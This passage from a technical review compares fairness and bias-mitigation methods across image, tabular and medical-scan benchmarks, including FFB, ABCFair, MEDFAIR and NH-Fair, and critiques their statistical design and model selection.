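Removing group information helped little with mislabelled chest X-rays, although by the same reasoning it should have helped, since a network that cannot distinguish the groups would have to use the blended 67.5 per cent. This is possibly because dropping or mislabelling cases also changes the base rates. If 20 in every 100 people in Group 1 are ill, dropping half of them leaves 10 positives among 90 people, and mislabelling half leaves 10 among 100. Hiding the group then conflicts with predicting the recorded label. Reducing sharpness does not change the base rates, and an adversary can easily use the loss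 of sharpness to identify Group 1. But CFair, which avoids the conflict over base rates when the groups differ only in prevalence, showed the same trends, so this conflict cannot be the full explanation.

The link with separability is statistically significant, but its cause is uncertain. Of the eleven combinations, the six with separability above 0.9 are also the only six that use chest X-rays. This makes the effect of separability hard to separate from that of image type, or of dataset size, since the X-ray datasets are much larger. Jones and colleagues also used one set of hyperparameters for all the datasets, chosen so that the adversary did no better than always predicting the larger group. A penalty strong enough to hide sex in a chest X-ray may be stronger than necessary for a retinal image, which contains little information about sex. Tuning the penalty for each dataset would show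 how much of the harm is avoidable.

The 2023 study warns that some of the original datasets may already under-record disease in certain groups. The test labels would contain the same bias, so a method that corrected it would score lower on accuracy.

### Several biases at once

All these experiments add one bias and identify it. In the CI-MNIST study, networks trained to ignore colour still relied on the position of a small box, which had not been identified as a bias. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, studied this problem using digits with seven sources of bias. Their dataset, Biased MNIST, has the same name as a simpler one that Tartaglione and colleagues used, in which background colour is the only bias.

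Shrestha and colleagues compared seven methods. Those that received labels for the biases did worse than plain training on these digits, and methods also exploited biases they had no labels for. The results also depended heavily on the data used for tuning. Shrestha and colleagues complain that earlier studies often tuned methods to the test set, which relies on information a real user would not have.

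Part of the difficulty is that a network has very few examples from which to learn that only the car matters. In UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars, the background and a second object in the picture each match the type of car 95 per cent of the time. If the two are otherwise independent, both are misleading in only 0.25 per cent of images, or 10 in every 4,000.

*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on newer datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy for eight of these methods, where each group is one combination of label and bias. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in a subset where it is 90 per cent correlated with gender, and Waterbirds links the type of bird to its background.

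| Method | Needs bias labels | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars (two biases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-independent | Yes | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| BAdd | Yes | 89.0% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| Bias Balance | Yes | 85.7% | 93.2% | 66.2% |
| EnD | Yes | 54.6% | 94.7% | 47.5% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |
| MAVias | No | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.7% | 90.9% | 72.5% |
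| Learning from Failure | No | 58.6% | 94.4% | 46.9% |

The two best methods on UrbanCars both supply the network with the biased attributes during training. One is the domain-independent network from the CIFAR-10S study. The other, *BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024), adds features that encode the known biases to the representation just before the final layer, so the encoder gains little by learning those biases. After training, the user drops the added features and refits the final layer. BAdd can therefore produce a fair representation without an adversary, although worst-group accuracy does not show whether the representation still encodes the attribute.

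Sarridis and colleagues say EnD, Bias Balance and GroupDRO did poorly on UrbanCars because these methods were designed for a single bias. This explanation fits Bias Balance, but EnD and GroupDRO also did badly on CelebA, which has one named bias. The settings may matter as much. The comparison used the same penalty weights for EnD on every dataset, but separate values for each dataset for FLAC and MAVias, which come from the same research group as the comparison. The results also don't include plain training, so they rank the methods but don't show which ones improve on it.

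Real datasets rarely have a single bias of uniform strength. In the full CelebA collection, earrings, lipstick, heavy makeup and blond hair all correlate with gender, to different degrees. The *BAdd* study found that about 24 per cent of the women and 2 per cent of the men have blond hair. If researchers label only one of these attributes, a network can still use the others.

Methods that need bias labels cannot run when nobody knows the biases. For this case, *VB-Mitigator* includes ImageNet-9, a set of ordinary photographs in nine classes. MAVias, which uses pretrained models to describe each image and pick out likely biases, was 96.9 per cent accurate on the original test images and 88.3 per cent when the objects appeared on backgrounds from another class. Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to images that are hard for an auxiliary network, fell from 94.3 to 78.7 per cent. However,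 the test measures reliance on backgrounds because researchers already suspected that backgrounds were a source of bias and knew how to replace them.

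## Benchmarks on tabular data

Most benchmarks on tabular data use unaltered records and measure how equal each method's predictions are and how much accuracy it loses. They do this because researchers cannot edit a census record the way they can change the colour or background of a photograph without affecting its label. Nobody knows what job or working hours a woman would have had as a man.

### Adult and its replacement

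Much of this work relies on the Adult dataset. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) cites dozens of papers that use it, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as a de facto benchmark, despite their known problems.

The Adult dataset dates from 1994 and has about 49,000 records. Most people in it have low incomes, so a model that predicts a low income for everybody is correct for about 75 per cent of the people and 89 per cent of the women. In *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark), Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) collected the accuracies that five papers reported on Adult, which range from about 68 to 85 per cent. They attribute the range to inconsistent data preparation, though the papers also tested different methods. Two of the five accuracies, including roughly 70 per cent for Zemel and colleagues, are lower than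 the 75 per cent achieved by predicting a low income for everybody.

The other two standard datasets, COMPAS and German Credit, are arguably worse. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) refused to use COMPAS because it has measurement biases and its features leak information about the label. They also point out that German Credit has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and that its encoding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. Several later benchmarks still use German Credit with sex as the sensitive attribute.

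Ding, Hardt and colleagues proposed a replacement for Adult in *Retiring Adult* (2021). Their software package, Folktables, builds five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. In the 2018 data that Cruz and Hardt used, each task has between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. ACSIncome, the successor to Adult, keeps the 50,000-dollar threshold, but about 41 per cent of the people in Han and colleagues' version earn more than that.

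### Datasets with little to correct

Before comparing methods, Han and colleagues checked whether plain training produces unfair models on each dataset. They trained ten networks per dataset with different random splits and seeds. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points, with gender first and race second.

| Dataset | Prediction | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
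| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 16.7, 12.2 | 14.2, 13.1 | Suitable |
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 9.1, 9.8 | 3.4, 9.7 | Suitable |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | 8.6, 9.6 | 12.9, 15.2 | Suitable |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | 2.1, 0.5 | 2.3, 4.6 | Unsuitable |
| ACSEmployment | Has a job | 0.6, 1.4 | 10.8, 3.5 | Unsuitable |
| ACSMobility | Moved in the past year | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.8 | Unsuitable |

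Three of the five Folktables tasks therefore have almost no demographic parity gap for a fairness method to reduce. Han and colleagues also rejected KDDCensus, another income dataset, when race is the sensitive attribute. They kept German Credit and a bank marketing dataset but warned that the gaps in both vary widely between runs. For gender in German Credit, the parity gap was 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4.

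Han and colleagues seem to base their verdicts on the parity gap, which is a questionable choice for ACSEmployment. Plain networks predict employment almost equally often for men and women, but the equalised odds gap is 10.8 points, three times as large as on ACSIncome. The true positive rates differ by only 0.9 points, so nearly all of the gap comes from false positives. Someone who cares about equalised odds could reasonably use this dataset, and Han and colleagues do say the choice of measure should depend on the application.

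### Adversaries and dependence penalties in FFB

The benchmark itself covers ten tables and four image tasks, with 45,079 experiments that took 14,428 hours on graphics processors. It compares plain training with the following methods:

| Method | What it adds to the loss |
|---|---|
| DiffDP, DiffEopp, DiffEodd | A smooth version of the gap in parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds |
| PRemover | An estimate of the mutual information between predictions and attribute |
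| HSIC | A kernel measure of dependence between predictions and attribute |
| AdvDebias | An adversary that sees the predictions |
| LAFTR | An adversary that sees the representation, plus a reconstruction error |

With only two groups, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) equals the MMD penalty from the Variational Fair Autoencoder, applied to the predictions instead of the representation and multiplied by a constant that depends on the group sizes.

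HSIC made the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on the tabular datasets. AdvDebias did badly, with scattered results that showed no visible trade-off. Raising the weight on its adversary did not reliably make predictions more equal, whereas raising the equivalent weight did for most other methods. Reddy and colleagues had also found this design unstable. LAFTR, whose adversary sees the whole representation, had the steadiest fairness scores during training, so not all adversarial methods are unstable.

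This ranking warrants some caution. To put all datasets on one plot, Han and colleagues divided each method's gap by the gap from plain training, even for the tasks they had judged unsuitable. On ACSMobility with race, the gap from plain training was only 0.11 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the ratios are almost meaningless. This may account for some of the scatter, though it would have affected every method.

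The image tasks use small photographs, 48 pixels on each side. Three tasks predict whether a celebrity in CelebA is attractive, is smiling or has wavy hair, and the fourth predicts an age group in UTKFace, a collection of about 24,000 faces. Plain training gave much larger parity gaps on the images than on the tabular data. The gap between men and women was 52 points for attractiveness, 34 for wavy hair, 26 for age and 14 for smiling. HSIC lost some of its advantage on images, scoring lower on both fairness and accuracy. The main image comparison leaves out AdvDebias and LAFTR, so it does not test fair representation learning.

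On both tabular and image data, fairness varied far more between runs than accuracy did. A network can look fair at one point in training and unfair shortly afterwards. Han and colleagues got stable results by lowering the learning rate in stages and stopping only when it was very small. This is sensible, because stopping at the step with the smallest fairness gap would favor networks that looked fair by chance.

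### How the question changes the ranking

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) doubt that a single ranking of fairness methods is useful. They compared ten methods that intervene at different stages. Four preprocessing methods, including the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, change the data before training. Five in-processing methods, including LAFTR, change the training. One post-processing method, Error Parity, sets a separate decision threshold for each group after training.

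They measured unfairness as the relative difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, using the group with the largest difference. For example, if 30 per cent of all people get a positive prediction but only 24 per cent of a group do, that group's violation is |0.24 / 0.30 − 1| = 0.2. For each method, they looked for the best performance that kept the largest violation below a chosen limit.

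Preprocessing methods rarely met strict fairness limits, even at their strongest settings. Zemel and colleagues' method met them when there were more than two groups, but its AUC was 63.0 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent for plain training. Preprocessing methods mainly improved the fairness measure they were designed for, whereas in-processing methods tended to improve several together. LAFTR, for example, achieved good trade-offs for equal opportunity even though the version tested could not target it directly. Defrance and colleagues suggest that LAFTR acts on bias at a deeper level, but they did not probe its representations to check this.

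The ranking of methods also depended on the form of the output. Error Parity was among the best methods when the benchmark scored yes-or-no decisions by accuracy, but it fell roughly 12 points below plain training when the benchmark scored probabilities by AUC. It fell because AUC measures how well a method ranks people, and yes-or-no decisions discard most of that ranking.

These results come from ACSPublicCoverage, one of the tasks that Han and colleagues judged unsuitable. The two benchmarks disagree less than they seem to, since a dataset can look fair simply because the groups are coarse. With two groups, plain training had a fairness violation of only 0.046 in ABCFair. The violation rose to 0.17 when Defrance and colleagues considered sex, age and race in parallel, and to 0.48 for combinations of the three, such as older Black women.

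### Guesses and real outcomes as labels

The ABCFair experiment most relevant to spurious correlations uses a much smaller table, SchoolPerformance, with 856 students. Each student has two labels: whether they actually succeeded, and a guess by someone who saw only some of their details. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses and tested them on both labels.

Fairer models were less accurate when tested against guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when tested against real outcomes. Methods with better trade-offs on the guesses also tended to do worse on the outcomes.

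Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of both boys and girls succeed, but people guess that 80 per cent of girls and only 60 per cent of boys will. A model that copies the guesses underrates boys. Enforcing demographic parity raises its predictions for boys, which looks like an error when the model is scored against the guesses, even though it corrects the predictions relative to the actual outcomes.

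This is the kind of biased annotation that Jones and colleagues describe, and it satisfies the condition in their theorem because the training and test labels come from different distributions. The result is evidence that fairness methods can help on tabular data when the labels change in this way. But 856 students and five random splits are a weak basis for ranking methods, and the recorded outcomes may themselves be biased.

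### Adjusting a good model's outputs

Cruz and Hardt asked whether changing the data or the training achieves anything that group thresholds cannot. Earlier comparisons had put thresholds at a disadvantage because they often used a better underlying model for the competing methods, and because they required exact equality between groups from thresholds while the other methods only came close to it.

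To remove the first problem, Cruz and Hardt invented "unprocessing". They take the scores from a fairness method and choose a threshold for each group that maximises accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the scores are without the constraint. For each dataset, the whole test went as follows:

1. They trained 1,000 models, using 20 algorithms with 50 random settings each. Four of the algorithms were ordinary ones, such as gradient boosting and neural networks. The others combined these with fairness methods, including that of Zemel and colleagues, or used a fair version of gradient boosting.
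2. They unprocessed every model on validation data and picked the one with the highest accuracy.
3. They reset this model's thresholds to maximise accuracy while keeping the equalised odds gap below a limit, and repeated this for limits from zero upwards in steps of 0.01.
4. They compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

The single adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the 95 per cent confidence intervals. This held for 11,000 models across 11 settings, which used the five Folktables tasks and a medical survey. Zemel and colleagues' method could make error rates nearly equal, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

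On three of the five Folktables tasks, the best underlying model came from gradient boosting combined with a fairness method rather than from plain training. One possible reason is extra computation, since the slowest fairness method took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

Theory had already suggested Cruz and Hardt's main result. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that thresholds are close to optimal if the scores are close to the true probabilities, and gradient boosting on large tables probably produces such scores. For someone who wants equal error rates on a table and is allowed to use the sensitive attribute for each decision, the case for anything more elaborate is now quite weak. Cruz and Hardt did not test LAFTR or any other adversarial method, but such a method would have to beat thresholding to justify its added complexity.

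Thresholds do not change the representation, though, so a probe would recover the attribute as easily as before. They also cannot add a feature that the model never learned. A model that classifies the coloured digits by colour alone gives every red digit the same score, so a threshold for red digits can only accept all of them, reject all of them or choose at random. Equalising the odds between colours then requires guessing, whereas changing the training might have taught the model to use shape.

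### What random splits leave out

FFB, Cruz and Hardt's study, and the Folktables experiments in ABCFair all split their records at random. These experiments can show whether a method is reliable across seeds and whether a simpler one does as well. But a random split cannot show whether a method that lost accuracy removed a shortcut or damaged something useful.

With Folktables, researchers can train a model on data from one US state and test it on data from another. This changes the distribution, but gender and income may well be linked in both states, so it does not test what happens when the link disappears.

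Han and colleagues criticise the benchmark by Reddy and colleagues for using datasets "without fairness implications", such as the coloured digits. This overlooks the benchmark's experiments on Adult and the advantage of testing on data without the spurious correlation, as it does with both the digits and a rebalanced Adult test set. Han and colleagues' own benchmark, FFB, uses more realistic data but has no such test. Its fairness measures also don't test whether the representation encodes sensitive attributes. Cerrato and colleagues recovered these attributes from the representations of several methods whose predictions on tabular data were fairly equal across groups.

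### An artificial feature that flips

*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) added a column to an ordinary table to create a shifted test for TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Given a table of labelled examples, TabPFN predicts the labels of new rows without further training. The synthetic tables come from simulated causal processes, so TabPFN might rely less on mere correlations. Liu and colleagues tested it both without modification and after fine-tuning, and applied no fairness method.

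Their artificial feature is a random number with a spread of 0.5. In the training data it averages 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones, but in the test data the average for positive cases changes to −1. The table gives results for Heart, a dataset of 303 patients, with the gaps averaged over age and sex. The first figure in each pair is from an ordinary test without the artificial feature, and the second from the flipped test.

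| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, fine-tuned | 0.99 → 0.88 | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.03 → 0.10 |
| TabPFN | 0.96 → 0.87 | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.06 → 0.10 |
| Random forest | 0.91 → 0.68 | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.09 → 0.30 |
| Neural network | 0.90 → 0.54 | 0.25 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.84 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.07 | 0.16 → 0.11 |

TabPFN lost about ten points of accuracy, and the others lost between 23 and 36. Logistic regression scored as fairer on both measures, but its accuracy fell to chance level. On Bank, a table of 5,000 customers, TabPFN's accuracy fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but its average equalised odds gap rose from about 0.12 to 0.22. The fine-tuned version's gap rose from about 0.09 to 0.27.

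The other two datasets in Liu and colleagues' study do not support their conclusion that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations. On Law, a table of law students, the accuracy of both versions of TabPFN fell from around 0.90 on ordinary data to 0.21, while the random forest scored 0.56. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to extreme imbalance in the labels and sensitive attributes.

The design of the flip suggests a more specific explanation. Only the positive cases change, so a model that relies on the artificial feature now classifies nearly all of them as negative, and its accuracy falls towards the share of negative cases. If the label is passing the bar exam, which most of these students do, that share is small and accuracy falls sharply. On Adult, three quarters of the people are negative cases, so the same failure reduces accuracy much less. TabPFN scored 0.75 on Adult and logistic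 regression scored 0.74, about what a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone, so these scores are not evidence of robustness.

TabPFN was robust to the artificial feature on the two datasets where it was already almost perfect without it. When the real columns nearly determine the label, any accurate model gains little from an extra feature. On datasets where the real columns predicted the label less well, TabPFN used the artificial feature much as the simpler models did. Causal pretraining may help, but this experiment cannot separate its effect from that of high accuracy.

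Liu and colleagues also simulated biased data collection by removing 70 per cent of one subgroup from the training data, such as women in Adult who work long hours. On Adult, TabPFN's accuracy was 0.81 with the biased training data and 0.86 with unbiased data of the same size, and its parity gap was 0.23 and 0.16 respectively. The random forest had the same accuracies but smaller parity gaps, 0.16 with the biased data and 0.12 with the unbiased data.

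### Removing the attribute during pretraining

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* builds the removal of sensitive information into a model like TabPFN. The resulting model, FairTFM, is trained on 300,000 synthetic tables. For each table, the training procedure picks a random column as the sensitive attribute, and an adversary tries to predict that column from the model's embedding. To apply the trained model to a new dataset, a user only has to mark the sensitive column in the labelled examples. The model doesn't need retraining or the sensitive attributes of the people it makes predictions about.

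The paper uses ACSIncome records from Alabama to compare FairTFM's embeddings with two older ways of preparing data: Zemel and colleagues' method and the Correlation Remover, which subtracts from each column whatever a linear model can predict from the sensitive attribute. Three ordinary classifiers were then trained on each version of the data, with gender, race and age in turn as the sensitive attribute.

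The paper reports its results as trade-off curves and gives no table of scores. With XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, and gender as the attribute, FairTFM's embeddings gave better trade-offs than Zemel and colleagues' method throughout, and the Correlation Remover made predictions much less fair. Results were similar for random forests and for the other attributes. The Correlation Remover worked best with logistic regression, which makes sense because logistic regression can use only linear traces of the attribute, while tree-based classifiers can also use nonlinear ones.

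On the raw columns, a probe predicted the sensitive attribute with an AUC of 0.783, averaged over the three attributes, so an ordinary model's embeddings hid very little of it. On FairTFM's embeddings, the probe came close to chance at a fairness weight of 25. At a weight of 0.7, a probe for income reached 0.805, compared with 0.834 on the raw columns. The paper calls the probes linear in one place and names XGBoost as the probe in another. Near-chance recovery by XGBoost would be much stronger evidence of removal than the same result from a linear probe.

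The paper's method also does not match its aim. The paper defines a fair representation as one that is independent of the attribute within each label class, which is the condition behind CFair. But the paper's adversary does not receive the label, so training pushes the representation towards being independent of the attribute overall, which conflicts with predicting the label when base rates differ between groups.

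The averages below cover 120 Folktables tasks, one for each combination of five predictions, three attributes and eight states. FairPFN is an earlier pretrained model that aims to satisfy a causal definition of fairness.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 0.770 | 0.801 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| XGBoost | 0.744 | 0.760 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| FairPFN | 0.690 | 0.695 | 0.043 | 0.078 |
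| FairTFM, weight 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, weight 25 | 0.688 | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.072 |

FairTFM with a weight of 0.7 is four points less accurate than TabPFN 2.5 and has about a third less unfairness. Some of the lost accuracy comes from its smaller network. On ten tasks, its final accuracy was very similar to that of an ordinary model of the same size and training, and its gaps were consistently smaller. The averages probably understate how well it works where bias is large, because 48 of the 120 tasks pair gender or race with a prediction that Han and colleagues judged unsuitable.

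The paper also reports that FairTFM has a higher AUC than XGBoost with a standard fairness constraint, 0.803 compared with about 0.70 on 12 tasks from other datasets. As in ABCFair, much of that difference comes from the form of the output, because the constrained method mixes yes-or-no classifiers at random. The constrained XGBoost was more accurate, at about 0.78 compared with 0.75. The paper does not test TabPFN 2.5 with a separate threshold for each group, which would be a stronger baseline. Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that it would be hard to beat on equal predictions, though it would need to know each new person's group and FairTFM does not.

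## Benchmarks on photographs of people and medical scans

Most models in the tabular benchmarks are small, and findings about them may not carry over to the deep networks that classify images. Zong and colleagues built MEDFAIR partly for this reason. They compared plain training with ten other algorithms on medical scans, and none of the ten did significantly better, whether the test scans came from the same source as the training scans or from elsewhere. The way the study tested for significance makes this result much weaker evidence against fairness methods than it appears.

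### Eleven algorithms on ten sets of scans

The ten datasets range from MIMIC-CXR, with 370,955 chest X-rays, to collections of a few hundred lung, retinal or brain scans. Each task is a yes-or-no diagnosis. The sensitive attributes are age, sex, race and skin type, and each experiment covers only one of them. Zong and colleagues tried 20 hyperparameter settings for every method on every combination of dataset and attribute, and averaged results over three random seeds. They trained more than 7,000 models, which took about 6,800 hours on graphics processors.

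Five of the algorithms try to remove the sensitive attribute from the representation or separate it from the rest: LAFTR, CFair, the adversarial method of Kim and colleagues, EnD, and ODR, which pushes the sensitive and task-related parts of the representation to be orthogonal. Resampling, GroupDRO and the domain-independent network use the attribute in other ways. SWAD and SAM do not use it. SWAD averages the network's weights over many training steps, and SAM searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

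Zong and colleagues list the likely sources of bias in each dataset, such as label errors or unequal group sizes. They name spurious correlation for only three of the ten datasets, one of heart CT scans and two of brain scans. So MEDFAIR mostly tests whether these methods help with other sources of bias.

### Which model to keep

Training one method at 20 settings produces 20 models, and someone has to decide which one represents the method. Zong and colleagues compared three rules. Here is an invented example in which group A makes up 80 per cent of patients:

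| Model | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 78% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 83% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 90% | 81% | 88.2% |

Choosing by overall performance gives model 1. The minimax Pareto rule first discards any model that another model beats for one group and at least matches for the other. From the rest, it selects the model with the best score for its worst-off group, which is model 2. The third rule, distance to optimal (DTO), selects the model closest to a hypothetical ideal that has the best score any model reached for each group, here 92 and 83 per cent. Models 1, 2 and 3 are 5.0, 4.0 and 2.8 points from this ideal, so DTO selects model 3.

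The study applied all three model-selection rules to plain training. On worst-group AUC, the minimax rule had an average rank of 1.49 out of three, where 1 is best, and the overall rule had 2.53, a significant difference. The minimax rule did not significantly reduce overall AUC. A hospital can therefore improve performance for its worst-off group of patients just by changing how it selects a model.

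The benefit is mostly small, though. Switching from the overall rule to the minimax rule raised worst-group AUC by an average of about 1.1 points across the 18 combinations of dataset and attribute, and never by more than 0.6 points on chest X-rays. The large changes came from small datasets, with a gain of 8.0 points on lung scans grouped by age and a loss of 6.8 points on three-dimensional retinal scans.

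Noise probably explains much of this. The validation set is 10 per cent of PAPILA's 420 retinal photographs. It includes about 18 photographs of people under 60, of which one or two show glaucoma. Any rule that uses this group's AUC to choose between models therefore depends on one or two positive cases.

### What the rank tests can detect

To compare the methods, Zong and colleagues used the minimax rule throughout, ranked all eleven algorithms on each combination, with 1 as the best rank, and averaged the ranks.

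| Method | Worst-group AUC, same source | Worst-group AUC, new source | AUC gap, same source | AUC gap, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 2.79 | 1.75 | 6.41 | 6.00 |
| LAFTR | 4.55 | 6.38 | 5.58 | 8.19 |
| ODR | 4.79 | 5.12 | 5.71 | 4.81 |
| Plain training | 5.12 | 3.88 | 5.64 | 5.94 |
| GroupDRO | 5.69 | 8.25 | 5.20 | 7.88 |
| Resampling | 6.13 | 5.50 | 7.49 | 5.06 |
| CFair | 6.60 | 7.19 | 6.38 | 6.25 |
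| Kim and colleagues | 7.05 | 7.88 | 5.64 | 4.19 |
| Domain-independent | 7.10 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 4.75 |
| SAM | 7.83 | 7.25 | 6.35 | 7.50 |
| EnD | 8.19 | 6.81 | 5.35 | 5.44 |

SWAD, which does not use the sensitive attribute, did best for the worst-off group, both on scans from the same source as the training data and on scans from a new source. LAFTR and ODR ranked slightly above plain training when the source was the same and below it when the source was new.

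The study used the Nemenyi test to decide which differences are significant. With k methods and N comparisons, two average ranks must differ by more than

Critical difference = q × √( k(k + 1) / 6N )

where q is about 3.22 for eleven methods at the 5 per cent level. For the 18 same-source combinations, this comes to about 3.6 ranks. Plain training has an average rank of 5.12 on worst-group AUC, so a rival would need to average about 1.5 or better, which means coming first or second almost everywhere. For the eight tests on a new source, the critical difference is about 5.3. Plain training's average rank there is 3.88, so even a method that came first in all eight tests would not have been significantly better. The test could not have produced any other verdict on worst-group AUC under shift.

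Ranking also gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. On the CheXpert X-rays, plain training had an AUC gap between men and women of only 0.02 points. That leaves almost nothing for a fairness method to fix, but this combination of dataset and attribute counts as much as any other.

The strongest evidence for removing information comes from CheXpert grouped by age. LAFTR raised worst-group AUC there from 78.4 to 83.5 and lost only 0.4 points overall. SWAD did better, with 84.5. These figures are hard to interpret because four methods scored between 54 and 62 and the other seven between 78 and 85. A gap that wide looks more like the result of runs defining their age groups differently than of differences between the methods.

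### Moving to another hospital

For six of the eight shifted tests, Zong and colleagues trained models on one of the two large chest X-ray collections and tested them on the other, with age, sex or race as the attribute. For the other two, they trained models on brain scans from 1.5-tesla scanners and tested them on scans from 3-tesla scanners. They chose every model using data from the source it was trained on, as a real developer would have to.

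Data from a new hospital differ in many ways, sometimes including the link between a patient attribute and the diagnosis. Race is linked to diagnosis in MIMIC-CXR, where 65 per cent of white patients' X-rays and 52 per cent of other patients' have an abnormal label, but not in CheXpert, where the figure is 90 per cent for both groups. If a network learned to use race as a clue on MIMIC-CXR, that clue would be useless on CheXpert.

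The results give no evidence that removing race helped. No method raised the AUC of the worse-off racial group by more than 1.2 points over plain training in either direction, and SWAD performed best.

However, worst-group AUC is a poor way to detect this shortcut. Suppose a network detects the disease correctly but adds 0.2 to every white patient's score. The order of patients within each group stays the same, so neither group's AUC changes, even though white patients now get more false alarms at any fixed threshold. AUC within groups would fall only if the network relied on race so heavily that it detected the disease less well. Overall AUC can reveal the added amount because it compares patients across groups. LAFTR's overall AUC was within 0.2 points of plain training's in both directions. Either the plain network barely used race or LAFTR did not stop its network from using it, and only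 a probe or a comparison of error rates could show which.

### Levelling down

Zong and colleagues report results for the worst-off group because predictions can become more equal between groups while getting worse for everyone. Philosophers and lawyers use "levelling down" to mean achieving equality by making the better-off worse off. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that fairness methods for image networks often lowered accuracy even for the worse-off group, though by less than for the better-off one.

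Equal opportunity permits levelling down. If a screening model detects 90 per cent of cancers in group A and 80 per cent in group B, detecting either 80 or 90 per cent in both groups would satisfy the criterion. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes levelling down to the practice of maximising accuracy subject only to an equality constraint. Raising group B's detection rate requires a better model or more false alarms, so the most accurate model that meets the constraint often detects fewer cancers in group A. The paper notes that a model cannot lower one group's rate in this way if it is not expressive enough to treat the groups differently. In principle, a representation containing no information about the group would also prevent this form of levelling down, though it might still reduce accuracy for everyone.

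Zietlow and colleagues offer an explanation for why the problem is worse in deep networks. They divide each group's error into label noise (N), error from a model that cannot fit the pattern (B, for bias) and error from having learned on a limited sample (V, for variance):

Error gap = | (N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B) |

A small model makes many errors on its training table, so a penalty on the gap can trade errors in one group for errors in the other. A deep network can fit its training images almost perfectly. N and B are then close to zero and both groups have almost no training errors, so the penalty has almost no gap to reduce. The gap on new images is roughly | V_A − V_B |, which a penalty computed on the training data doesn't measure.

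Such penalties still narrow the gap between groups on new images. Zietlow and colleagues suspect this happens because the penalties make the network worse, perhaps by adding noise to its gradients, since a classifier that guesses treats both groups alike. Their argument covers only fairness criteria that a perfect classifier satisfies. When base rates differ between groups, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity, so a penalty for that violation still affects training.

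Their experiments used CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute and 13 labels. They ran existing code for oversampling, adversarial training, fairness penalties, the domain-independent network and several other methods, and compared each with its own plain baseline. Every existing method lowered accuracy for both men and women. Wang and colleagues had found that the domain-independent network beat plain training on CelebA, but they used a different measure of performance.

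The only method that helped the worse-off group was the paper's own, which makes new training images by blending similar faces inside an image generator. With men and women as the two groups and 10,000 training images, the version that favours the weaker group raised worst-group accuracy from 85.7 to 85.9 per cent. However, it also widened the gap in true positive rates from 23.2 to 25.0 points, making the model less fair by that measure. With four groups, one for each combination of gender and label, and 160,000 images, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent and the gap shrank from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

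Zietlow and colleagues conclude that developers should judge models by their performance on the worst-off group. This is good advice when the test data resemble the data in use, but it can mislead when a correlation is about to disappear. In the worked example, replacing the colour rule with the shape rule counts as levelling down because it lowers accuracy for both colours on a same-distribution test, yet it greatly raises accuracy on the balanced test. The CelebA results cannot rule out cases like this.

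### A benchmark that forbids harm

Tan and colleagues built the objection to levelling down into the rules of NH-Fair, the benchmark they published in February 2026. For every group a, a fairness method must satisfy

Risk of the new model in group a ≤ risk of the plain model in group a

They apply the rule in steps:

1. They tune plain training thoroughly and choose one model by the DTO rule.
2. For each fairness method, they look for models that do better than this one in both groups, and take the one with the smallest accuracy gap.
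3. If there are none, they look for models that help the worse-off group at the other's expense.
4. If there are none of those either, they take the model closest to plain training among those that harm both groups.

The benchmark makes its choices on validation data and checks them on test data. It has seven image datasets: CelebA, UTKFace and FairFace (faces), Facet (people in everyday photographs), HAM10000 and Fitz17k (skin lesions), and Waterbirds. Each method was allowed 100 to 200 hyperparameter searches per dataset, compared with 20 in MEDFAIR, and the full benchmark took more than 10,000 GPU hours.

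The table shows how many datasets had each outcome for the two groups on test data, compared with plain training. RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations to the training images, and GapReg adds the fairness gap to the loss.

| Method | Both groups better | Only the worse-off group better | Both groups worse | Only the better-off group better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
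| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| LAFTR | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| DFR | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
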